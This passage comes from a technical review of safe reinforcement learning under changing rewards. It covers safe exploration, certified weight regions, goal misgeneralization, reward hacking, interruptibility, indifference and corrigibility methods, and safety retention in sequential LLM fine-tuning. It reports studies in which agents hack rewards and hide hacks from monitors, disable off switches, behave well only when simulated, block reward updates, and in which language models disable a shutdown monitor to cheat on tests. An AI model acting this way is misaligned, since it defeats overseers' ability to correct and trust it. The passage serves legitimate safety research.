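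In a version of the four-room building with traps, estimating the weight led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Less frequent estimates led to more failures, though still fewer than with a fixed weight. The method also generally had the fewest failures in two simulated robot environments, though some still occurred because the agents explored.

### Exploring safely before the reward is known

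An agent can also learn what is dangerous before it receives any reward. Xiong and colleagues add safety costs to reward-free exploration. Their agent keeps a list of the next states it has seen after each action and an estimate of each state's cost. Before every episode, it recomputes which states to avoid, then explores the actions it is most uncertain about among those it estimates to be safe.

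Once the exploration is over, the agent can plan for any reward function. With high probability, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's, and its expected violation per episode is at most $\varepsilon$. The number of episodes this takes is of order

$$\Big(\frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon} + \frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is the length of an episode. For small $\varepsilon$ the second term in the first bracket dominates, and that term is the same as for a similar method without safety limits. Safety therefore adds little to the amount of data needed.

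The agent still violates the safety limits while exploring, because it starts with no knowledge of the environment and treats every action as safe until it learns otherwise. Over $T$ steps its violations add up to order $\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2$. Leaving out constants and the second term, violations in an environment with 100 states would total about 10,000 after a million steps, an average of 0.01 per step, and the average would keep falling. A related lower bound applies to agents that already have a reward. Any method that learns to collect nearly as much reward as the best safe policy in every environment must accumulate violations of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in at least one of them.

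A designer who expects the reward to change many times may still prefer this approach, because the agent makes most of its mistakes once, perhaps under supervision, and does not repeat them after every change. The guarantee holds only with a limited number of states, fixed dynamics and costs, and at least one policy that is safe from the start.

### A certified region of network weights

A neural network can also forget how to avoid a hazard while it learns the new reward. Elastic weight consolidation may not prevent this, because a strong enough reward can outweigh its penalty. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, replace the penalty with a hard boundary:

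1. The designer supplies a rule that labels actions as unsafe, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". A program uses it to list every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
2. Starting from a network that already behaves safely, the method gives each weight an interval around its current value. It makes these intervals as wide as possible while it can still prove that every network within them picks a safe action in every listed state.
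3. The agent trains on the new task with any gradient method. After each update, the method moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

For the proof in the second step, the method passes the intervals through the network layer by layer to get limits on the outputs that hold for every combination of weights in those intervals. It then checks that the total probability of the safe actions is high enough. If a state has $k$ safe actions and this total is above $k/(k+1)$, at least one safe action has a probability above $1/(k+1)$ and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. With three safe actions, the total has to be above 0.75.

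The theorem states that the updated agent never picks an unsafe action in the old task, at any point in training. It requires a finite set of states and actions, a safe action in every listed state, an original policy that is safe by the margin above, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. Because of the last condition, the theorem does not cover the random actions the agent takes to explore. It also does not guarantee that the region contains a policy that performs well on the new task.

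Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with holes in it. After the agents had learned a second lake, the researchers tested them on the first again, with ten runs per method:

| Training on the second lake | Critical states with a safe action | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% |
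| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% |
| Certified region | 100% | 100% |

All three methods learned to cross the second lake every time. In the first row, unsafe choices in only 12% of the critical states led to a violation in 90% of episodes. On larger lakes, the certified agent stayed safe on the old task, but at the largest size it did slightly worse on the new one.

The holes are in different places on the two lakes, so the certificate does not guarantee safety on the second. The method would suit a reward-only change better. If the hazards do not move, the list of safe actions is the same in both tasks, and the certificate for the old task also covers the new one. However, the Frozen Lake agent receives a task label as part of its input, so the proof would also have to include the listed states with the new label.

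### Violations at the moment of the switch

The broadest comparison so far is in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, which tests eight methods with five runs each. It requires a policy to earn as much reward as possible in the current task, stay close to its earlier performance on old tasks, and keep within the safety limits of all tasks so far.

Two of its three benchmarks change the dynamics but not the reward. A simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" have to run without exceeding a speed limit, and they lose or regain limbs every million steps. In the third, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A mug of coffee stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. The reward changes from task to task while the cost stays the same, but the objects change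 too, so none of the three benchmarks changes only the reward.

The table shows six of the methods. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, divided by the agent's earlier gain on that task. The two costs have different units.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety or memory | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
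| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO, which checks the predicted cost of each update | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty weight | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| The same, with a more elaborate weight controller | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Safe EWC combines elastic weight consolidation with a fixed penalty for cost. On the cheetah, it had the lowest cost and little forgetting, but it earned less reward than plain PPO. On the arm, no method was successful, safe and resistant to forgetting. The three with low forgetting scores had hardly learned the tasks, so they had little to forget. Costs on the arm also varied widely, and the standard deviation for plain PPO was more than twice the average.

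The penalty weight may explain Safe EWC's poor success with the arm. The weight was 5, as in the 2025 study, but a mug lying flat has a cost of 90 at every step, which makes the penalty 450 per step. If the benchmark used Meta-World's newer rewards, the arm's reward was at most 10 per step. The weight would then be too large, the reverse of the delivery robot's problem, and the arm would do best to stay away from the mug and the task behind it.

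Violations rose at the start of new tasks for every method whose costs the study tracks over time, although the safety limits had not changed. In Safe Continual World, CPO's cost jumped when the arm first moved from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC showed no such jump. The study attributes the first jump to a change in dynamics, and also concludes that CPO forgets its safety limits when the reward changes. Because objects and rewards changed together, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

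When the researchers added the cost to the network's loss function instead of subtracting it from the reward, the cheetah's cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak in the loss function. But the reward, forgetting and cost matched those of the method with no penalty to the last printed digit. A recorded cost does not depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient, which would explain the match.

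Averages over a whole task can hide a brief jump. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, therefore recommend testing immediately after each update and counting the harm done in rejected trials, resets and recovery. They also note that small risks add up. If the chance of a violation in round $k$ is at most $\delta_k$, the chance of at least one violation over all rounds is at most the sum of the $\delta_k$. A robot with a 0.1% risk at each change of reward could face a risk of up to 20% over 200 changes.

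### Actions that spoil later tasks

A safety cost covers only the harms that someone thought to list. An agent can also make a later task impossible through an action that is harmless by every current measure. For example, a robot told to clear a workshop might burn the empty boxes and then have none left when its reward changes to packing.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent an extra reward for keeping its options open. Each possible future task $i$ gives a reward of 1 for reaching a certain goal state, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the best value the agent could achieve in that task from state $s$. When the current task ends in state $s$, the agent receives

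$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$ and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. Before the end, it receives $1-\gamma$ times this amount at each step, so that staying in $s$ forever is worth the same as ending there. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal.

Suppose the corridor has no exits, and a one-way door leads from cell 2 into cell 1. The robot is in cell 2 and can finish its task there for a reward of 0.5, or go through the door and finish in cell 1 for a reward of 1. From cell 2 it could later reach all five cells, and the average of the discounted values is (0.9 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73)/5 = 0.87. From cell 1 it can reach only cell 1, so the average is 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, and leaving out the discount for the extra step, finishing in cell 2 is worth 1.37 and finishing in cell 1 is worth 1.20,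 so the robot finishes in cell 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the values are 0.93 and 1.10, so it goes through the door.

An older approach rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This is a special case of rewarding the agent for being able to complete future tasks, where the only task is to return to the start. The more general version also penalizes the agent for losing other options.

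The method suits problems where only the reward changes, because what the agent can reach depends only on the dynamics. A universal value function, trained to reach any goal state, would already contain the values $V_i^*$. But as with a penalty weight, a $\beta$ that works for one reward may not work for another. If a new reward makes finishing in cell 1 worth 5 instead of 1, the robot goes through the door at $\beta = 1$ as well.

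The extra reward also protects only the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes it as based on the agent's ability to complete future tasks. If a robot locks a door and has the only key, it can still go everywhere, so it loses almost none of the extra reward, even if its owner can no longer get in.

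## Old goals, flawed rewards and influence over the change

When the reward changes, an agent can respect every safety limit and still keep pursuing the old goal, exploit a flaw in the new reward, or interfere with the change itself. All three problems can occur without any event that the safety cost counts.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

After the corridor switched from task A to task B, the Q-learning agent kept heading for the left exit. It could still walk there as well as before because the dynamics were the same. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies a related failure, called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

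Their experiments change the environment and keep the reward the same. In CoinRun, a video game, the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward, so training could not separate the two goals.

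Training on many rewards can leave the same ambiguity. Suppose a lamp always hangs over the better of a corridor's two exits, and the agent learns to walk towards the lamp. If the owner swaps the payoffs but forgets to move the lamp, the agent will walk to the wrong exit. Occasional training episodes with the lamp over the worse exit might prevent this. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

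A low score under the new reward could also mean that the agent has lost its skill. Scoring the same behaviour under the old reward helps to distinguish lost skill from pursuit of the old goal. An agent that walks left from cell 3 in task B earns 0.81 of a possible 1.62, but under task A's reward it earns the maximum of 3.24. An agent that had forgotten how to walk would score badly under both rewards.

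Langosco and colleagues formalise this comparison by asking whether a goal explains the behaviour better than an arbitrary policy does. Suppose an agent with a goal is equally likely to have either exit as its goal, while an arbitrary policy assigns a random direction to each of the five cells. Walking left from every cell then has a probability of 1/2 if the agent has a goal and 1/32 if its policy is arbitrary, so the behaviour is 16 times as likely with a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. An agent that has never seen cells 4 and 5 may not meet this condition, and would then need experience of those cells as well as a corrected goal.

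Distinguishing a wrong goal from poor skill matters because the usual remedy for poor skill can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's reward model is biased, a better model of the dynamics helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the LoCA test, for example, DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at T1, and more accurate predictions of movement would only have made it better at reaching T1.

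### New rewards bring new flaws

A correct safety filter still works when the reward changes, but the designer has to check each new reward function for flaws. As with violations, even a small risk of a serious flaw with each change adds up over many changes. An agent is reward hacking when it collects reward through such a flaw without doing what the designer intended.

The bonus of 0.5 for stepping into cell 3, from an earlier example, would be a flaw if the designer meant it only as encouragement on the way to an exit. A planner given this reward function paces between cells 3 and 4 from the first episode. A Q-learning agent trained on task B starts in cell 3 and walks right, so it doesn't step back into cell 3 and receive the bonus unless it explores. An agent that adapts quickly reveals the flaw sooner, while the designer may still be watching, and also responds sooner to a corrected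 reward.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured when reward hacking takes over. They trained small language models on coding problems with loopholes that let a model earn reward without solving the problem. Their 325 runs covered 33 training recipes, which differed in model size, order of problems, learning rate and number of attempts per problem. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts used a loophole.

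The onset of hacking came earlier when the model made more attempts per problem, which supports the idea that an agent that searches harder finds flaws in the reward sooner. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also made hacking worse. However, a model that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach the onset earlier, so a test before training is a poor guide on its own to when the onset will come.

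Deng and colleagues then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a smaller model and used it to predict the onset of hacking for eight new recipes on a larger one. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. Models trained 96.6% longer before hacking took over when the simulator chose the order of problems, but the loophole remained. The runs do not show how quickly a model that has adapted to one reward finds the flaws in the next.

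Comparisons of finished models support the same conclusion. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models on identical tasks and finds that reinforcement learning after initial training is associated with substantially higher rates of hacking. Penalizing hacks that a monitor catches is a risky remedy because the model may learn to hide them, as Deng and colleagues note.

### When the agent can affect the switch

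So far, the reward has changed regardless of what the agent does. Khetarpal and colleagues' active non-stationarity covers the other case, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give it a formal model. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process is a tuple

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

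where $\theta$ identifies the reward function now in force. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability of the next state and the next reward function together, so an action can alter both. In their applications, $\theta$ stands for a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which an AI system may influence.

Treating $\theta$ as part of the state, as with the hidden task in the corridor, would make the problem an ordinary decision process only after someone had decided which reward function to use to evaluate each step. Different reward functions can favour different policies, and the model does not specify which one to use.

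Suppose the corridor is in task A, with a reward of 4 at the left exit and 2 at the right. The agent is in cell 3, and the owner is about to raise the right exit's reward from 2 to 10. The agent can block the change without penalty. Whether or not it does, it will then walk to the best exit under the reward in force, as it would after retraining.

| Choice | Return by the old reward | Return by the reward in force |
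|---|---|---|
| Block the switch, walk left | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Allow the switch, walk right | 1.62 | 8.10 |

Judged by the old reward, blocking is worth 3.24 − 1.62 = 1.62, because it prevents the agent from later walking to what the old reward counts as the worse exit. Judged by whichever reward is in force, allowing the switch is worth 8.10 − 3.24 = 4.86. (If the agent could simply ignore the new reward and walk left anyway, the old reward would give it no reason to block.)

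Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to this choice and to a variant in which the payoff changes only if the agent triggers the switch itself:

| Objective | What it counts | Switch comes unless blocked | Switch comes only if triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the reward then in force | Allow | Trigger |
| Final reward | Every step by the reward in force at the end | Allow | Trigger |
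| Initial reward | Every step by the reward in force at the start | Block | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Each step by the reward that would apply if the agent did not interfere | Allow | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, with interference forbidden | Allow | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Only the next step, by the reward in force | No preference | No preference |
| Privileged | Every step by one reward that the designer considers correct | Depends on the reward | Depends on the reward |
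| ParetoUD | Only policies that every reward rates at least as high as inaction | Allow | Leave alone |

Real-time reward looks reasonable when the owner initiates the change, but in the last column it leads the agent to change its own goal for an easier 10 points. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Its first attempt scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, and every later one scores +100 by his new preferences, so the total reward is positive from the third step onwards. Initial reward avoids this but can lock in preferences that a person would have outgrown.

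In the corridor, natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all leave the owner's decision alone because they treat whatever happens without the agent as the standard. That standard is a poor fit for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people for the better. ParetoUD often permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

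### What training rewards

These calculations show which behaviour each objective favours, but training may not teach the agent that behaviour. Suppose the reward switches only between training episodes. When the agent leaves the corridor, its Q-learning target is the payoff alone, with nothing added for later episodes. The episode returns 3.24 whether or not the agent blocked the next switch, so no update favours either action. If blocking takes an extra step, the return falls to 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, and training discourages blocking.

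The same is true of a planner, because its model has no data on switches. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that if a form of influence takes at least $N$ steps, an agent trained over fewer steps cannot carry it out, so it cannot learn that the influence increases reward. But short training horizons do not remove every incentive for influence. Clickbait gets a click immediately, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead does not account for the user's later loss of trust.

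The lack of a training signal for blocking a reward switch is a weak safeguard. That signal appears when a switch happens within an episode, or when the agent learns from one unbroken stream of experience. Even without it, an agent could block a switch because of a habit it learned elsewhere, such as removing obstacles, or because it reasons about its own training, as some language models do.

### Paying the agent for the difference

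One remedy cancels the incentive directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, add a single corrective reward at the moment when the reward function changes from $R$ to $R'$:

$$C = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_{R'}$$

The first term is the best return the agent could still have earned under the old reward. The second is the return its own policy $\pi$ will earn under the new reward. In the corridor, $C$ is 3.24 − 8.10 = −4.86, so the total after the switch is 8.10 − 4.86 = 3.24. The agent would get the same total by blocking the change, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the switch and for the new reward afterwards.

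They illustrate the problem with a robot that is rewarded first for giving wristbands to adults at a concert and later for serving drinks to anyone who wears one. If the robot maximizes the sum of the two rewards, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. With the correction, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

However, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an indifferent agent could delete the correction without expecting to lose anything. They suggest reducing the second term slightly by multiplying it by $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent in the corridor would get 3.32 after the switch, which gives it a reason to keep the correction but also a small reason to cause the switch. An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the owner's ability to make changes. If the cable carrying the new reward lay across the agent's shortest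 route, saving one step would be reason enough to cut it.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

An owner may want to override an agent's actions while it is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Trips outside therefore earn about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the designer wanted it to go out.

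They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, outside the task itself. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as though no one will ever interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property, but Sarsa, a similar method, does not. Q-learning's target contains the highest value in the next state, whereas Sarsa's contains the value of the action that actually follows:

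$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{next})$$

Interruptions therefore affect Sarsa's values but not Q-learning's, which assume the best next action even if someone prevents the agent from taking it.

Suppose a supervisor in task A turns the agent round nine times out of ten when it reaches cell 2. With Q-learning, stepping left from cell 3 is still worth 0.9 × 3.60 = 3.24, so the agent keeps trying to go left. With Sarsa, the same step is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1.46 + 0.1 × 3.60) = 1.51, less than the 1.62 for stepping right, so the agent learns to avoid the cell where the supervisor interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's own policy in its update, instead of the forced one. Even Q-learning needs some uninterrupted steps, because it must keep trying every action in every state.

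Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the result depends on whether the quantity an algorithm optimizes includes the overrides, not on whether the algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa. The repaired Sarsa still learns about its own current policy, but in a grid world with an off switch it left the switch alone, as Q-learning did. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which searches for policies with high total reward, disabled the switch.

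Ignoring interventions has a drawback. In a second grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves after that were random. Agents trained with the two methods that had not interfered with the off switch drank the whisky, because they ignored its effect on their later actions. Agents trained with the other two methods avoided it. In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act and stopped it if it cheated in the simulation. The agent trained with the evolutionary method learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality.

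Safe interruptibility also does not extend to changes of reward. If the agent can see which reward is in force, Q-learning treats a switch within an episode like any other change of state. The agent would learn that the state after the switch is worth 8.10, so it would trigger the switch if it could.

### Learning a reward without steering it

Many agents have to learn the reward from people while acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit manipulation of this process. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it learns on average. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent only discovers them. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

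A chess example shows why the weaker condition is not enough. A coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent receives a reward for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward. Each reward function still has a one-half chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent does best by reversing the reward and then losing on purpose.

Armstrong and colleagues tested agents in a small grid world where the agent, like a child, asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the answer is "banker", collecting money gives a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", collecting a stethoscope gives a reward of 1. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the mother's opinion is correct. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and without an answer it weights the two reward functions equally. The counterfactual agent uses the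 answer it would have received by following a fixed policy of walking to the mother.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its return by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

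In the first two rows, the agents know what each parent would say. In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps to hear an answer it could predict, because its reward changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids the question because the answer would make its task less rewarding. The process in the third row is unriggable but still lets the agent choose whose opinion counts.

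The counterfactual method can make any process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written down if no one had turned the agent on. The agent can forge a note, but the forgery is no evidence of what the person would have written. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious drawback for anyone who expects to change the reward, because an owner who corrects a reward after watching the agent is modifying the process while it runs.

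### Goals that accept updates

An agent might instead accept correction because it is unsure of its goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the off-switch game, in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an agent can benefit from letting a person stop it. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 1 and a 40% chance to it being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2. Waiting for a person who knows the answer and will stop a bad plan has an expected value of 0.6. If the robot is certain that the plan is good, both options are worth 1, and even a tiny penalty for waiting makes it act alone.

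*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents normally have settled goals, which would make this protection unreliable. *The Oversight Game* also cites a result that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies on a ranking of objectives instead of uncertainty. Several objectives, including keeping the off switch usable, rank above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them.

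Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, aims to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one, meaning that it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through approved channels. First, the designer lets the agent refuse any update at no cost. The agent then receives, for each action $a$, the reward

$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s,\ a \text{ while refusing updates}) + \delta \cdot [\text{the agent accepts updates}]$$

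where $Q$ is the value under the original goal, $\delta$ is a small bonus and the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, which it receives before the action takes effect.

Suppose the agent in the corridor must use a step to block the switch. Under the original goal, walking left while refusing updates is worth 3.24, and blocking first is worth 2.92. The new reward gives $3.24 + \delta$ for walking left while accepting updates and at most $2.92 + \delta$ for blocking, so the agent walks left and accepts the switch if it comes. Hudson proves that the converted goal is corrigible and loses no performance as long as no update arrives. The argument holds only if every way of blocking reduces the agent's return. If blocking did not reduce it, as in the first version of the example, the agent would be indifferent to blocking.

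In one of Hudson's grid worlds, an agent earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. The intended behaviour was to pick fruit normally and accept the update, and the converted goal came closest to it. A large bonus for updates did almost as well overall, but it made the agent pass by ripe fruit in search of an update.

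Hudson also described the converted goal to three language models in their instructions, rather than training them on it. The models had coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected in their reasoning that they meant to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the original goal and 1% of the time under the converted one. Under the converted goal they still tried to cheat in 92% of cases, because the conversion keeps the original goal's flaws. A person still has to notice the flaw and send a better reward, and Hudson warns that an agent may do serious damage before then.

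## Language models trained on one reward after another

Developers also train language models in stages. They first train a model to predict text, and in later stages train it to be helpful, refuse dangerous requests, solve maths problems or use software. Each of these later stages can use a new reward, so developers need to know how much of the earlier behaviour will survive.

### Text as an environment

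A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, starting with the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The dynamics only append that token to the text, so each action leads to exactly one next state. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

These dynamics are known and never change, so a planner could in principle adapt to any new reward by comparing all possible responses. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ responses of just ten tokens, which is too many to compare. Developers instead train a policy and carry its weights from one reward to the next, which exposes language models to the same kind of forgetting as control agents.

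Training a language model on one reward after another differs from a reward-only change in two ways. First, the prompts, which are the starting states, often change along with the reward. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* that the "helpful" and "harmless" parts of a public dataset shared less than 1% of their prompts. In the corridor, tasks A and B required opposite actions in the same cell. Such direct conflicts are rarer when the prompts differ, but the model answers old and new prompts with the same weights, so training on the new prompts can still change its answers to the old ones.

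Tools and users also affect the dynamics, because they add text that the model did not write. In Plaut (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, the agents call tools that a second language model simulates. If a developer updates a tool, or users start to reply differently, the dynamics change too.

### Three ways to train

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and learns from their rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

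Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward. It makes the model more likely to give answers that a person or another model has written. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of answers, of which one is preferred. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it increases

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}$$

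where $\pi_{ref}$ is the model at the start of the stage. The preferences stand in for a reward function, but the model does not try out answers of its own.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same new tasks. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs.

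As the language models improved at a new task through reinforcement learning, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with large losses.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the relative entropy used in earlier sections, between the starting model and the trained one on prompts from the new task. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over answers, it is

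$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it generally changes if they swap places. In a small image classifier, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{new})$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved, including the importance-weighted distance behind elastic weight consolidation, explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{new})$ explained 71%.

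Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. X is wrong, while Y and Z are both right. The table compares three ways to become right 99% of the time:

| Model | X | Y | Z | KL(start‖new) | KL(new‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the ratio of Y to Z | 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Learns from examples of Y | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.83 | 0.82 |
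| Learns from examples of Z | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.20 | 2.16 |

The last three models score the same on the new reward, but the one that copied Z has moved about twice as far as necessary by the first measure. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward whatever answers are in its examples. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers, which are more often Y than Z, so it tends to keep the model closer to where it began.

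Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised method with rewards of 0 and 1. The method converges to the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{start})$ among those that always succeed. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{new})$, best predicted forgetting. The difference does not matter in the example, because the four-to-one split between Y and Z minimises both divergences at a fixed error rate. However, the proof makes assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet, and ordinary gradient steps in the example would favour Y by more than four to one.

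Two experiments support the explanation. In the image classifier, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. On the science questions, a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while one that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers rather than from learning from mistakes.

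This bias can preserve earlier behaviour only when that behaviour is compatible with the new reward. If only Z earned the new reward, every successful model would have to give up Y. The study also measured general abilities rather than behaviour learned from an earlier reward, and its language models were small by current standards.

### Does safety training survive a later reward?

Plaut tested this with agents on 144 tasks that can go wrong even though most of the requests are legitimate. In one task, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it asked for the dose.

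Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness. If $S$ is a model's safety score after the training in the subscript, the share of the safety gain that persists is

$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after later helpfulness training, with a range of 64% to 105% across models and settings. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after later safety training. Both stages used the same training tasks and simulated tools, so this experiment comes close to a reward-only change. However, weak helpfulness training would produce the same results, since it would neither undo the safety training nor withstand it. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out.

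Other studies used different later training and tests. Bhandari and colleagues also used DPO, on several datasets. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used supervised training on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders of the three. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) included a test that used GRPO to train safety-trained models further, with a reward for helpfulness.

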